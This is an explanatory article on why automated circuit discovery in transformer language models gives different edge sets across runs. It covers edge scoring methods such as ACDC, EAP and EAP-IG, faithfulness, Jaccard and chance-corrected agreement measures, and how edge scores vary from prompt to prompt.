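# Run-to-run instability of automated circuit discovery

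## What is a discovered circuit, and what counts as another run?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. One of its main products is the circuit, a small part of the network that, on the available evidence, accounts for one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Researchers first found circuits by hand, through long series of experiments on individual components. Since about 2023, they have also used programs to search for circuits, a method called automated circuit discovery. These programs take a language model and a set of prompts, and return a list of connections inside the model.

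Running such a program again with slightly different prompts, or with one setting changed, often changes the list, even though the model's weights are the same. Knowing what the list contains helps explain why.

### The model as a graph

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. This vector begins as an encoding of the token. A stack of layers then updates the vector. The layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons, small feed-forward networks), which work on one position at a time. Each component "reads from" the stream by taking its current state as input and "writes to" the stream by adding its output.

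Because components only ever add, the stream at any depth is a plain sum of everything written so far. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of component i as

yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁)

where y₀ is the initial encoding, the other y terms are the outputs of earlier components, and fᵢ is whatever component i computes. Each term in the bracket is one component's contribution to another component's input, and an experimenter can tamper with it while leaving the other terms alone. That contribution is an edge. The components are the nodes, together with the model's input at one end and its output at the other, and the whole drawing is the computational graph. Edges can skip layers. A head in layer 2 has an edge to every head in every later layer.

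GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, is the usual test subject. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it. In this model, 157 nodes write to the residual stream: the input, 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. Each head has three separate inputs, the query, key and value, which together determine which positions the head draws on and what it carries over. If each of the three counts as its own destination, 31,320 edges run into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output, which gives the same total.

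Other counting conventions give different totals. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts 32,923 edges in the same model. The extra 432 edges are exactly three per head, so the count probably also includes the links from each head's query, key and value to the head itself. Without the split into query, key and value, the total falls to 11,611. Researchers can also draw the graph more finely, with a node for every neuron or every token position. A circuit is a subset of the edges in the chosen graph, so comparing two circuits edge by edge makes sense only if both come from the same graph.

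### One pair of prompts

The indirect object identification (IOI) task, which Kevin Wang and colleagues studied by hand in GPT-2 small, illustrates most of the vocabulary. In Hanna and colleagues' version, one clean prompt begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the correct next word is "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally". Only one word changes, but the prompt no longer gives any reason to predict "Mary" over "John".

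Success is measured by the logit difference, which is the model's logit for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". A logit is the raw score of a candidate next token before the scores become probabilities. Across the IOI prompts of Hanna and colleagues, GPT-2 small's logit difference averages 3.80 on the clean versions and 0.03 on the corrupted ones. The two versions of a prompt differ by only one word, so the increase from 0.03 to 3.80 must depend on that word.

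Activation patching measures how much an edge affects the model's output. The researcher runs the model on the Sally prompt and stores every component's output, then runs it on the John prompt and, at one chosen edge, substitutes the stored value for the current one. Suppose the edge goes from a head in layer 7 to the query of a head in layer 9. That query now receives the layer 7 head's output from the Sally prompt, while everything else that reads from the layer 7 head still receives its output from the John prompt. If the logit difference falls from 3.8 to 3.1, the edge's effect on this prompt is 0.7. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, measure an edge's impact by the absolute size of this change. An edge score is either that number or an estimate of it.

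Ablation means removing an edge's contribution and putting another value in its place. Researchers have used zero, the average value over a dataset, and the value from a corrupted prompt. Ablating an edge with a value from a corrupted prompt is the same operation as patching it. The choice of replacement matters. Hanna and colleagues cite a warning from Lawrence Chan and colleagues that zeros can push a model's internal values outside their normal range, so that the model breaks even when the ablated part was unimportant. Conmy and colleagues prefer corrupted values, partly for a similar reason, but they also repeat their experiments with zeros.

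Patching tests one edge with everything else intact. Faithfulness is the reverse test: keep the circuit's edges and ablate all the others at once. At each node, an incoming edge that belongs to the circuit delivers the sender's current output, and an edge outside it delivers the stored corrupted output. Hanna and colleagues then rescale the result as

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the metric with only the circuit intact, b is the full model's value on clean prompts and b′ its value on corrupted prompts. The full model scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0. With the IOI figures above, a circuit that produced a logit difference of 3.00 would score 2.97 / 3.77, or about 0.79. Their own target was a circuit with 1 to 2% of the edges and a score of at least 0.85. Other researchers instead use the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from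 another, between the circuit's predictions and the full model's. On either version faithfulness is a fact about outputs, and nothing in the formula rules out a second set of edges with the same score.

Two other tasks are common in this literature. In the greater-than task, the prompt is a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and the model should favour two-digit endings above 41. The corrupted version has a start year ending in 01. In the subject-verb agreement (SVA) task, the prompt is a phrase such as "The keys on the cabinet", and the next word should be a verb that agrees with the subject in number ("are" rather than "is"). The corrupted version replaces "keys" with "key".

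### From edge scores to a circuit

Conmy and colleagues describe a workflow in which researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, then decide how finely to divide the model, and finally use patching to search the graph and remove whatever seems unnecessary. Automated discovery takes over the last step, but a person still makes the earlier choices.

Within that stage the methods share a common outline, however different their engineering:

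1. Score each edge on each pair of clean and corrupted prompts.
2. Combine the scores over all the pairs, normally by taking the mean.
3. Select a subset, either every edge above a threshold or a fixed number of top-scoring edges.
4. Test the faithfulness of what remains.

The last two steps vary somewhat. Hanna and colleagues also prune selected edges that contribute nothing, since an edge out of a node with no inputs left in the circuit carries only corrupted values. Bhaskar and colleagues test the circuit on a separate set of prompts, and they remark that earlier work had evaluated circuits on the same examples used to find them.

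Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) describe this outline in statistical terms in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. Each edge has an average score over all the prompts that one could write for the task. Nobody can compute this average, so the researcher estimates it from a finite sample and applies a selection rule to the estimates. In this description, a circuit depends on the sample and the rule as well as the model.

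Four methods come up repeatedly. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from Conmy and colleagues, works backwards from the output, tries deleting each edge in turn, and makes the deletion permanent if it changes the output by less than a threshold. Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed and colleagues, estimates all the edges' scores at once from gradients, the rates at which the metric responds to small internal changes, and keeps the highest-scoring edges. EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients), from Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradients over several blends of the clean and corrupted prompts, because the gradient at a single point can be near zero even where fully swapping clean for corrupted would have a large effect. Learned edge masks, from Bhaskar and colleagues, give each edge a weight between 0 (its corrupted value) and 1 (its clean value), train all the weights together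 to preserve the model's predictions with as few edges as possible, then round each weight to 0 or 1.

EAP and EAP-IG follow the outline step by step. ACDC combines the first three steps because it decides whether to keep each edge before testing the next one, with earlier deletions left in place. Mask training also scores and selects in one process.

### What counts as another run

A run is one complete execution of a discovery method on one trained model, with fixed prompts, settings, search order and random seed. Another run is an execution in which at least one of these differs.

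| What may differ | Examples |
|---|---|
| Sampled prompts | A fresh draw from the same prompt generator; a bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement from one dataset (Méloux and colleagues) |
| Order of examples | The same prompts, shuffled |
| Threshold or edge budget | ACDC thresholds of 0.0575 and 0.00398 on IOI (Conmy and colleagues); budgets from 30 to 2,000 edges (Hanna and colleagues) |
| Search order | Heads within a layer from the highest index to the lowest, or the other way round (Conmy and colleagues) |
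| Scoring rule | EAP or EAP-IG; logit difference or KL divergence; mean or median over prompts |
| Ablation | Zero, average or corrupted values |
| Random seed | The random draws in mask training; the random choice of a corrupted partner for each prompt |

Some rows don't apply to some methods. Plain EAP sorts its scores and keeps the top of the list, so it has no search order to vary. The order of examples matters only when a method updates something as it goes through them, because a mean is the same in any order. Mask training does make such updates, since it uses stochastic gradient descent to adjust the mask values after each batch of examples. Bhaskar and colleagues' version also draws random numbers to set those values during training.

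With every row of the table fixed, most methods should return the same edges every time. EAP makes a few passes through the model, averages the scores and sorts them. ACDC tests edges in a fixed order against a fixed threshold. Even mask training should give the same result if the seed is the same. Slight rounding differences between machines could in principle swap two edges with almost equal scores, but this is a minor exception. The phrase "run-to-run instability" can therefore mislead a little if it suggests that results vary for no apparent reason. When two runs return different edges, the useful question is which ingredient changed between them.

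How we define another run also affects what a disagreement between runs means. If the only difference is a fresh sample of prompts from the same generator, the researcher is still asking the same question, and any change in the edges is sampling error. A switch from corrupted values to zeros is harder to classify, because an edge's importance measured against zeros is arguably a different quantity from its importance measured against the Sally prompt. Méloux and colleagues use "variance" for sensitivity to resampled data and "robustness" for sensitivity to the choice of counterfactual and to settings.

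Papers differ on whether rewording the prompts gives another run on the same task or a new task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) took four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and ran discovery on each. It did this separately for each sentence template, on the view that different templates have different circuits. Méloux and colleagues treat a paraphrased set of prompts as a variation on the same task. If the edges change when the wording does, the first view implies that the researcher has moved to another task, while the second implies that the method is unstable. Which is right depends on how broadly the researcher meant to define the task, and papers do not always make that explicit.

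These distinctions matter because published circuits often rest on a single run. The IOI circuit in the opening figure of Conmy and colleagues came from one ACDC run, with one threshold, 50 prompts from one template, and heads not split into query, key and value. Their appendix includes another IOI circuit from a lower threshold, which shows that the figure is one of several possible ones. Readers usually have less to go on. Méloux and colleagues observe that circuit discovery results seldom come with any estimate of uncertainty. Researchers nonetheless write of "the IOI circuit", although a single run cannot establish that there is only one.

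Researchers may also do more runs than they report. In the workflow that Conmy and colleagues describe, researchers repeat the process with slightly different prompts or a different level of detail until the explanation satisfies them. A circuit found this way is the last of a series, and a reader who cannot see the earlier ones cannot tell how much they differed. Those differences may not matter much to someone who only wants a smaller network that behaves like the original, but they matter a great deal to someone who wants to identify which heads perform the task or compare two tasks by the edges they share.

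## How is agreement between two circuits measured?

Two runs on the same graph return two lists of edges, and the simplest comparison counts the edges that appear on both lists. The count needs scaling, since 100 shared edges is a lot for circuits of 120 edges and little for circuits of 5,000. Most papers scale it with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared edges by the number of edges in either circuit:

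J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J is 1 when the circuits are identical and 0 when they have no edge in common. If two circuits of 200 edges each share 100 edges, each also has 100 that the other lacks, so 300 edges appear in at least one of them and J = 100/300 ≈ 0.33.

The index here is only a third, even though half of each circuit is also in the other, because a swapped edge counts twice. If one run replaces a shared edge with a different one, the numerator falls by one and the denominator rises by one. For circuits of equal size, the shared fraction of each is 2J / (1 + J). A J of 0.56, roughly the average that Méloux and colleagues found when they resampled prompts, therefore means that about 72% of each circuit is shared. A J of 0.8 means about 89%.

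### Chance and size

A J of 0.33 is far higher than random selection would produce. Suppose two runs each picked 200 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges at random. On average they would share 200 × 200 / 32,491 edges, or about 1.2, which gives a J of about 0.003. Ten or more shared edges, a J of at least 0.026, would occur less than once in a million such draws. Hanna and colleagues make this comparison with the hypergeometric test, which gives the probability that random selection would produce at least the observed overlap.

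Random selection is a weak standard, though, because some edges matter for almost anything the model does, such as the one from the input to the first MLP block. When Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for different tasks, circuits for unrelated tasks often had an edge-level J between 0.05 and 0.15, many times the chance level for circuits of that size. Two runs on the same task with a J of 0.1 would therefore pass a significance test easily but agree no better than circuits for two unrelated tasks. Overlap is also higher when researchers count nodes instead of edges. Every pair of tasks in that study had a node-level J of at least 0.25.

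The chance level rises with the share of the graph that a circuit keeps. If both circuits keep a fraction p of the edges, random selection gives a J of about p / (2 − p). *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* used circuits of 6,000 edges in one analysis of IOI in GPT-2 small, which gives a chance level of about 0.10. The chance level can also differ between models on the same task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on five models from Pythia, a family of open language models, using a task in which the model must copy a word from earlier in the prompt. ACDC kept about 31% of 1,324 edges in the smallest model, for a chance level of about 0.18, and 2.8% of 80,581 edges in the largest, for a chance level of about 0.014. The same J therefore indicates slightly less agreement beyond chance in the smallest model.

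Statisticians met this problem earlier in feature selection, the choice of which input variables a predictive model should use. Ludmila Kuncheva's consistency index corrects for it. If two runs each choose k edges out of n and share r of them, the index is

K = (r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n)

The term k²/n is the overlap expected by chance, so the index K is 0 at the chance level and 1 when the circuits are identical. For two 200-edge circuits in GPT-2 small that share 100 edges, K is 0.497, almost the same as the uncorrected share of 0.5. For two 6,000-edge circuits that share 3,000 edges, J is again 0.33 but K falls to 0.39. The correction hardly matters for small circuits, which are the goal in most papers, but it becomes important when circuits include a large part of the graph.

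Unequal sizes distort J much more. If a 100-edge circuit lies wholly inside a 200-edge one, J is only 100/200 = 0.5, even though the two runs don't contradict each other anywhere. In general, J can't exceed the smaller size divided by the larger. The tables of Méloux and colleagues contain an extreme case. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, one scoring rule kept 7 edges and another kept 448. Their J was 0.016, almost as low as if the circuits shared no edges, yet the larger circuit must contain all seven edges of the smaller one, because 7/448 is 0.016.

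Directed containment separates the two situations. It divides the shared edges by the size of one circuit instead of the size of the union:

containment of A in B = |A ∩ B| / |A|

In the Llama example, containment is 1 in one direction and 0.016 in the other. Makou and colleagues report it alongside J because J is symmetric and can't show that one circuit is a subset of another. They extracted circuits from prompts made of rarer words and from prompts made of more common words, and found that the rare-word circuits contained a larger share of the common-word circuits' edges than the reverse. A large enough circuit contains any other, so containment needs to be reported in both directions, along with the sizes of both circuits.

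### More than two runs

When there are many runs, the usual summary is the mean J over all pairs. A hundred runs give 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, but the pairs are not independent. Each circuit appears in 99 of them, so one odd circuit lowers 99 values. A standard error that treats the pairs as independent will usually be too small. Leaving out one run at a time and checking how far the mean moves is safer. Smaller designs have the same problem. For its resampling results, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports a mean and standard deviation over six values of J, which all come from four circuits.

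Different patterns of agreement can also have the same mean. Suppose 100 runs fall into two groups of 50, with identical circuits inside each group and a J of 0.2 between the groups. The mean is about 0.6, although the method only switches between two circuits. It would be the same if the method found a slightly different circuit each time and every pair agreed moderately. Méloux and colleagues saw more than one peak in some of their GPT-2 small results. They consider this consistent with non-identifiability, where several circuits satisfy the criteria equally well, but add that a few borderline edges could also produce it.

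Inclusion frequency is the share of runs whose circuit contains a given edge. Méloux and colleagues computed it over 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Of the 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, 231 in at least 10% of them, and 94 in at least 30%. The most frequent edge, from the second-to-last MLP block to the output, appeared in 91.5%. Their table lists four edges above 80%, but the caption of the accompanying figure gives seven.

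These figures can be read as reassuring, since 98.6% of the graph never appears, but very few edges are near certain to appear. An inclusion frequency also depends on which runs it covers. The researchers varied the resampling, the scoring rule, the way of combining scores, the ablation and the pruning together, so an edge with a frequency of 50% might appear in half of all prompt samples, or in every sample under one scoring rule and in none under another.

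Sarah Nogueira and colleagues, also working on feature selection, built a chance-corrected measure directly from inclusion frequencies. It avoids pairs and allows circuits to differ in size:

Φ = 1 − (mean of s² over all n edges) / [(k̄/n)(1 − k̄/n)]

Here k̄ is the average circuit size, and s² is the variance of an edge's status (1 if selected, 0 if not) across the runs. For an edge with inclusion frequency p over M runs, s² = p(1 − p) × M/(M − 1). An edge selected in every run or in none adds nothing to the instability, and an edge selected in half the runs adds the most. If all circuits have the same size, Φ equals the mean of Kuncheva's index over all pairs. Méloux and colleagues, Makou and colleagues and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* use the plain Jaccard index instead.

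Researchers can also use inclusion frequencies to merge many circuits into one. The union keeps every edge that any run selected, so it can only grow as runs are added. The intersection keeps only the edges that every run selected, so it can only shrink. A consensus circuit lies between them, keeping edges selected in more than a chosen share of runs, such as half. Méloux and colleagues also compare circuits with a "median circuit". In every task where they report this comparison, at least one candidate circuit matches the median exactly, so the median is probably the candidate closest to all the others and not the result of a vote on each edge.

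A merged circuit may be one that no run ever returned, so it needs its own faithfulness test. Suppose a model can carry the same information along any of three routes, and each run keeps one of them. Each route then has an inclusion frequency of about a third, and a majority vote removes all three. Something like this may explain a result from Makou and colleagues. They found that the edges present in all five of their prompt conditions, which they called the universal core, recovered between 14% and 71% of the full circuits' accuracy on their own, depending on the model. Edges shared by most but not all of the conditions accounted for nearly all of the remaining accuracy.

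### Comparing scores instead of lists

J depends only on whether each edge is in or out of the circuit. With a budget of 200, an edge that drops from rank 199 to rank 201 changes J as much as one that drops from first place to last. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the edge scores before applying any cut-off. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation compares the scores' values, while a rank correlation compares only their order. Kendall's rank correlation, for example, is the share of edge pairs that the two runs put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

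Kendall's measure mostly reflects how two runs order edges that neither would keep, because nearly all the edges are irrelevant. GPT-2 small's edges form about 528 million pairs, and in 98.8% of them neither edge is in the top 200. Hanna and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared EAP and EAP-IG with full activation patching. EAP's ranking agreed better with activation patching by Kendall's measure, although EAP-IG found circuits that were at least as faithful and often much more so. They then calculated the fraction of the top n edges that each method's ranking shared with activation patching's. EAP-IG did better on this measure for n below about 50, the range that contains the most important edges. The top-n measure is the same as the shared fraction 2J / (1 + J), so it again requires a cut-off, but calculating it for many values of n shows whether two rankings disagree near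 the top or further down.

### Agreement in behaviour

Two circuits can share few edges and still give the same answers. Circuit error measures this as the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differs from the full model's. The average KL divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens, not just the top answer. Méloux and colleagues found the two measures highly correlated. KL divergence is infinite if the circuit gives a token a probability of exactly zero and the full model does not. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports infinite values in Pythia-160M caused by rounding, although in theory a language model never outputs an exact zero.

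Both measures compare a circuit with the model, not with another circuit. If two circuits each have an error of 0.1, they may fail on the same prompts and agree everywhere else, or fail on different prompts and disagree on up to a fifth of the data. To tell which is the case, researchers have to run both circuits on the same prompts, or run each on the prompts used to find the other, as in the transfer tests described in a later section.

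Méloux and colleagues summarise the spread of such measures with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the absolute mean. This allows comparison between quantities with different units, but the coefficient gets large when the mean is close to zero, even if the values vary little. In their paraphrasing experiments, the IOI circuits in GPT-2 small had the smallest variance in circuit error of any model and task, but also the highest coefficient of variation, 0.40. Their average error was only about 0.01, so even tiny fluctuations were large relative to the mean.

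Normalised faithfulness has the same weakness in a more serious form. Its divisor, b − b′, is the full model's own effect, which is comfortably large over a whole dataset but may be close to zero on a single prompt. Consider two invented prompts:

| | Model, clean (b) | Model, corrupted (b′) | Circuit (m) | Gap between circuit and model | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 3.80 | 0.03 | 3.42 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
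| Prompt 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 20 |

The circuit's output differs from the model's by the same amount on both prompts. The circuit seems nearly perfect on the first prompt and absurd on the second only because changing the second prompt barely changes the model's own output.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* shows that this happens with real prompts. The paper measures unfaithfulness, the distance of the score from its ideal value of 1. On one subject-verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, unfaithfulness rose from 0.27 with a circuit of 31 edges to around 80 with a larger circuit, although adding edges should lower it. Across prompts, very high unfaithfulness tended to occur where the model's own effect was near zero, while the unnormalised gap was generally larger where the model's effect was larger. Very high unfaithfulness on one prompt is therefore poor evidence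 that the circuit is missing something important there.

The same paper proposes a "pessimistic" version that smooths out the erratic dependence on size. It gives a circuit the worst unfaithfulness found at its own size or any larger one, so adding edges can never make the score worse. For whole datasets, the paper recommends dividing the summed effect of the circuit by the summed effect of the model, as Hanna and colleagues do, instead of averaging the ratios for each prompt. In the invented example, the average of the ratios is about 10.4, and the ratio of the sums is 3.79/3.79, or exactly 1. The ratio of the sums is closer to the truth, but it overstates the agreement because the circuit falls short on one prompt and overshoots on the other, and the two errors cancel. They don't cancel in the average absolute gap, which is 0.38 here and would be worth reporting alongside the ratio.

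### What counts as high agreement?

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the mean pairwise J is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They say that a principled threshold would need wider discussion.

Chance is unlikely to produce a J above 0.8, because two random circuits would reach 0.8 only if each kept about 89% of the graph, and no useful circuit is anywhere near that large. Circuit size is a bigger problem for this threshold. Two 200-edge circuits can differ by 22 swapped edges and still pass, but two nine-edge circuits that differ by one swap fail because their J is exactly 0.8. Very small circuits can therefore pass only if most pairs of runs agree completely. If a rule lets the number of edges vary, any pair in which one circuit is at least 25% larger than the other also fails, even if the larger circuit contains every edge of the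 smaller.

If two circuits have one edge each, J can only be 0 or 1. Of the eight combinations of model and task tested with the bootstrap, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small had a mean J above 0.8, with a perfect 1.00. In a separate comparison of settings for that model and task, all but one of the settings returned a circuit with a single edge. The only circuit in the study that meets the proposed standard is therefore almost too small to be unstable.

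Passing a fixed cut-off also depends on the number of prompts, because averages over more prompts vary less between resamples. A stability score means little without a faithfulness score because, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* points out, a method that returned the same edges regardless of the task would score 1. Comparing a score with repeated runs under unchanged conditions is probably more informative than using a fixed cut-off. In Pythia-160M, for example, Makou and colleagues found a mean J of 0.557 between circuits from different word-frequency bands and 0.589 between circuits from repeated draws from the same band. Word frequency therefore appears to have had little effect on agreement.

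J still gives a marginal edge and a vital one the same weight. Two 200-edge circuits that share 180 edges have a J of 0.82 and pass, even if one of them lacks the edge from the input to the first MLP block, without which the circuit may not work at all. Conversely, two circuits with a J of 0.33 may share every important edge. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core of edges, with the others varying from run to run.

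One standard way to add weights is to compare each edge's absolute scores in the two runs, then divide the sum of the smaller scores by the sum of the larger ones. An edge scores zero in a run that left it out. If the 100 shared edges in the first example have the same scores in both runs and make up 95% of each circuit's total, the weighted index is 0.95/1.05, or about 0.90, compared with 0.33 for the plain index. Hanna and colleagues suggest a weighted distance between graphs for a similar reason, and they encourage researchers to publish edge scores with their circuits, since a list of edges alone isn't enough to calculate such a measure.

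## Why do edge scores differ from prompt to prompt?

A run averages each edge's score over many pairs of prompts, so using different prompts gives a slightly different average, which may move an edge near the cut-off to the other side. This happens more often when the score varies more from pair to pair. Some of that variation comes from the model itself, and some comes from the approximations researchers use to estimate scores with less compute.

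### The exact score

Take a clean prompt x, a corrupted prompt x′ and an edge e. Let L be a loss, here the logit difference with its sign reversed, so that a higher L means a worse answer. The exact score of the edge on this pair is

S(e, x, x′) = L(x, with e patched from x′) − L(x)

The edge in the earlier IOI example therefore has a score of 0.7. An edge's score is positive if it helps the model reach the right answer and negative if it works against that answer. Apart from its sign, this score is what Méloux and colleagues call the natural indirect effect, a term from causal mediation analysis. The natural indirect effect is the part of the changed word's effect that passes through this one edge.

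S has a definite value for each edge on a given pair of prompts, but computing it takes a separate patched run for every edge and pair. For 1,000 pairs in GPT-2 small, that comes to more than 32 million runs.

An edge's score depends on the pair of clean and corrupted prompts, partly because attention depends on the tokens in the prompt. A head that copies names to the end of the sentence may attend strongly to "Mary" and weakly to a rarer name. On some prompts a second head may supply the same name, so patching the first head's edge has little effect. Replacing "Sally" in the corrupted prompt with another third name can also change the score, even if the clean prompt stays the same.

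### What EAP and EAP-IG approximate

EAP avoids the patched runs by using a gradient. Hanna and colleagues write its score as

EAP(e) = (z′ − z) · ∇L(x)

where z and z′ are the sending node's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the receiving node's input, taken on the clean prompt. EAP assumes that the loss keeps changing at this rate all the way to the corrupted value. If the loss follows a straight line between the two values, EAP is exact, and any bend in the line produces an error.

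Saturation is the best-known case. An attention head that already gives 99% of its attention to one token hardly reacts to a small change in its input, so the gradient is close to zero. A full patch may still move the attention elsewhere and make the answer wrong. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum et al., 2024) names saturated attention as a cause of false negatives, which are components that matter but receive a score near zero. KL divergence from the model's own clean predictions is an extreme example. It is zero on the clean prompt and can't go lower, so every gradient there is zero. EAP therefore gives every edge a score of zero and can't rank them.

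EAP-IG takes the gradient at several points between the two prompts and averages:

EAP-IG(e) = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

Here x and x′ stand for the prompts' token embeddings, the vectors that encode their tokens, because text itself can't be blended. With m = 1, the formula is the same as EAP. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5.

An invented example shows how saturation affects edge scores on different prompts. Suppose an edge carries a number a and affects the answer only through an attention weight of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and the loss is minus that weight. Across three prompts, the corrupted value of a is always −1, but the clean value varies. Blending the corrupted and clean versions of a prompt moves a between these values in equal steps.

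| Clean value of a | Exact score | EAP | EAP-IG, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

The exact scores differ by a factor of about 1.6. The EAP scores differ by a factor of almost ten, and the lowest is for the prompt where the edge matters most. The approximation adds variation because the slope at the clean prompt changes far more between prompts than the total effect does. The EAP-IG scores are much closer to the exact ones.

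EAP-IG has its own errors, and using more steps would not remove them all. The averaged gradient would give an edge's exact score if a researcher moved only that edge towards its corrupted value, in very small steps, and left everything else clean. But this would need separate passes for every edge. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) put the compute needed to integrate gradients component by component at about 25 GPU-days per task in models with 8 billion or more parameters. EAP-IG avoids this computation by blending the whole prompt, so every edge moves at once and the gradients come from internal states that no single patch would produce. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* adds that an edge's value may change mostly in one step, while the formula weights all steps equally, and its method corrects the weights.

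EAP's errors are large in practice. Syed and colleagues compared its scores with exact ones on a Python documentation task in a small model and found an R² of only 0.27, so one set of scores accounts for about a quarter of the variance in the other. They infer from the best-fit line's slope of 0.531 that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but a weak correlation lowers the slope by itself. If the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope and R² together imply that both sets of scores have almost the same spread, which points to poor agreement more than to a general doubling. Syed and colleagues did find real overestimates for several outlying edges, where the metric changed quickly as the edge began to move and then levelled off. Gradient errors can therefore go in either direction.

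Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with exact scores on all six of their tasks, and that EAP's correlation was always lower, but the typical size of the error was about the same for both methods. The benefit of dealing with saturation varies by task. *EAP-GP* (2025), which proposes another remedy for saturation, reports results for circuits with 0.8% of the edges on a country-capital task, where faithfulness was 44% with EAP, 75% with EAP-IG and 83% with the new method. On a gender-bias task, all three methods scored 98% or more at every circuit size listed.

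A constant error would be easy to correct, but Zhang and Wang's analysis suggests that this one depends on the prompt. They studied attention heads and neurons, not edges, and expanded the error as

exact − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where δ is the change in the component's value and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which records how the gradient itself changes as that value moves. The first term is usually the larger. One might expect it to come from the component's own activation function, but the curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based on local curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Most of the error thus arises in the layers after the component, whose state differs from prompt to prompt. Some of it may still be predictable, since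 Zhang and Wang also cite a method that learns systematic errors from a few exact measurements and applies the corrections to other prompts.

### The mean as a target

In the statistical framing of Méloux and colleagues, the target is each edge's mean score over the distribution D of prompt pairs that represents the task:

μₑ = E[S(e, x, x′)], with (x, x′) drawn from D

The circuit comes from estimates of these means:

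C = A(estimates, Λ)

where A is the selection rule and Λ its settings, such as the edge budget.

If the estimator is EAP, an edge's average score over a dataset differs from μₑ because of sampling error and bias. Sampling error is the difference between that average and the one EAP would give over all possible prompts, and it changes with every fresh dataset. Bias is the difference between EAP's average over all possible prompts and μₑ. Because the bias is the same in every run, it can't make two runs of the same method give different results, but it can lead both to select the same wrong edges.

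### How large is the spread?

Méloux and colleagues calculated the score of every edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt, both exactly and with EAP, and compared the standard deviation of each edge's scores across prompts with their mean. The standard deviation was often close to half the mean for exact scores, and often exceeded the mean for EAP scores.

According to the main text, the paper's main figure shows IOI, but the appendix describes another plot as the same experiment on IOI "rather than Greater-Than", which implies that the main figure shows Greater-Than. The captions describe the same pattern in both plots, so the conclusion probably doesn't depend on which task the main figure shows.

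EAP's scores generally had lower means and standard deviations than the exact scores, but the means shrank proportionally more, which raised the ratio of standard deviation to mean. This ratio is the right measure because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking, so what matters is the spread relative to the differences between edges' scores. Near-zero gradients from saturation would shrink the means in this way, but the experiment did not test for the cause.

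Exact patching takes so much compute that the researchers ran this experiment only on GPT-2 small, leaving out the two Llama models used elsewhere in the paper. The comparison also leaves out EAP-IG, so the EAP figure is not a measurement of EAP-IG. It doesn't show how much of EAP's spread comes from real differences between prompts and how much from approximation error; the paper proposes separating the two in future work. The summary covers edges in general, but instability depends mainly on edges near the cut-off.

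### Scores that change sign

Some edges help on one prompt and hurt on another. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed average EAP-IG scores for each of ten data samples. In GPT-2 small on IOI, 9.1% of edges had a positive average in some samples and a negative one in others. In Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions, the share was 6.5%. An edge's average can change sign only if its scores on individual prompts include both signs, so at least as many edges must change sign between prompts.

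These shares may overstate the problem. The count excludes only edges whose mean score was within a millionth of zero, so many of the remaining edges could be far too weak to enter any circuit. The paper does not report how many ranked near the top.

A strong edge's scores can also cancel across prompts. If an edge scores +0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the other half, its mean is zero, and a rule that ranks edges by the size of the mean will leave it out even though it matters on every prompt. A small excess of one kind of prompt in the sample decides whether the mean is slightly positive or slightly negative. Syed and colleagues appear to avoid this by taking the absolute value on each pair before averaging, which would give the edge a score of 0.5. However, this also gives pure noise a positive score. An edge whose scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation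 0.10 gets an average absolute score of about 0.08, and would outrank an edge that scores 0.07 on every prompt.

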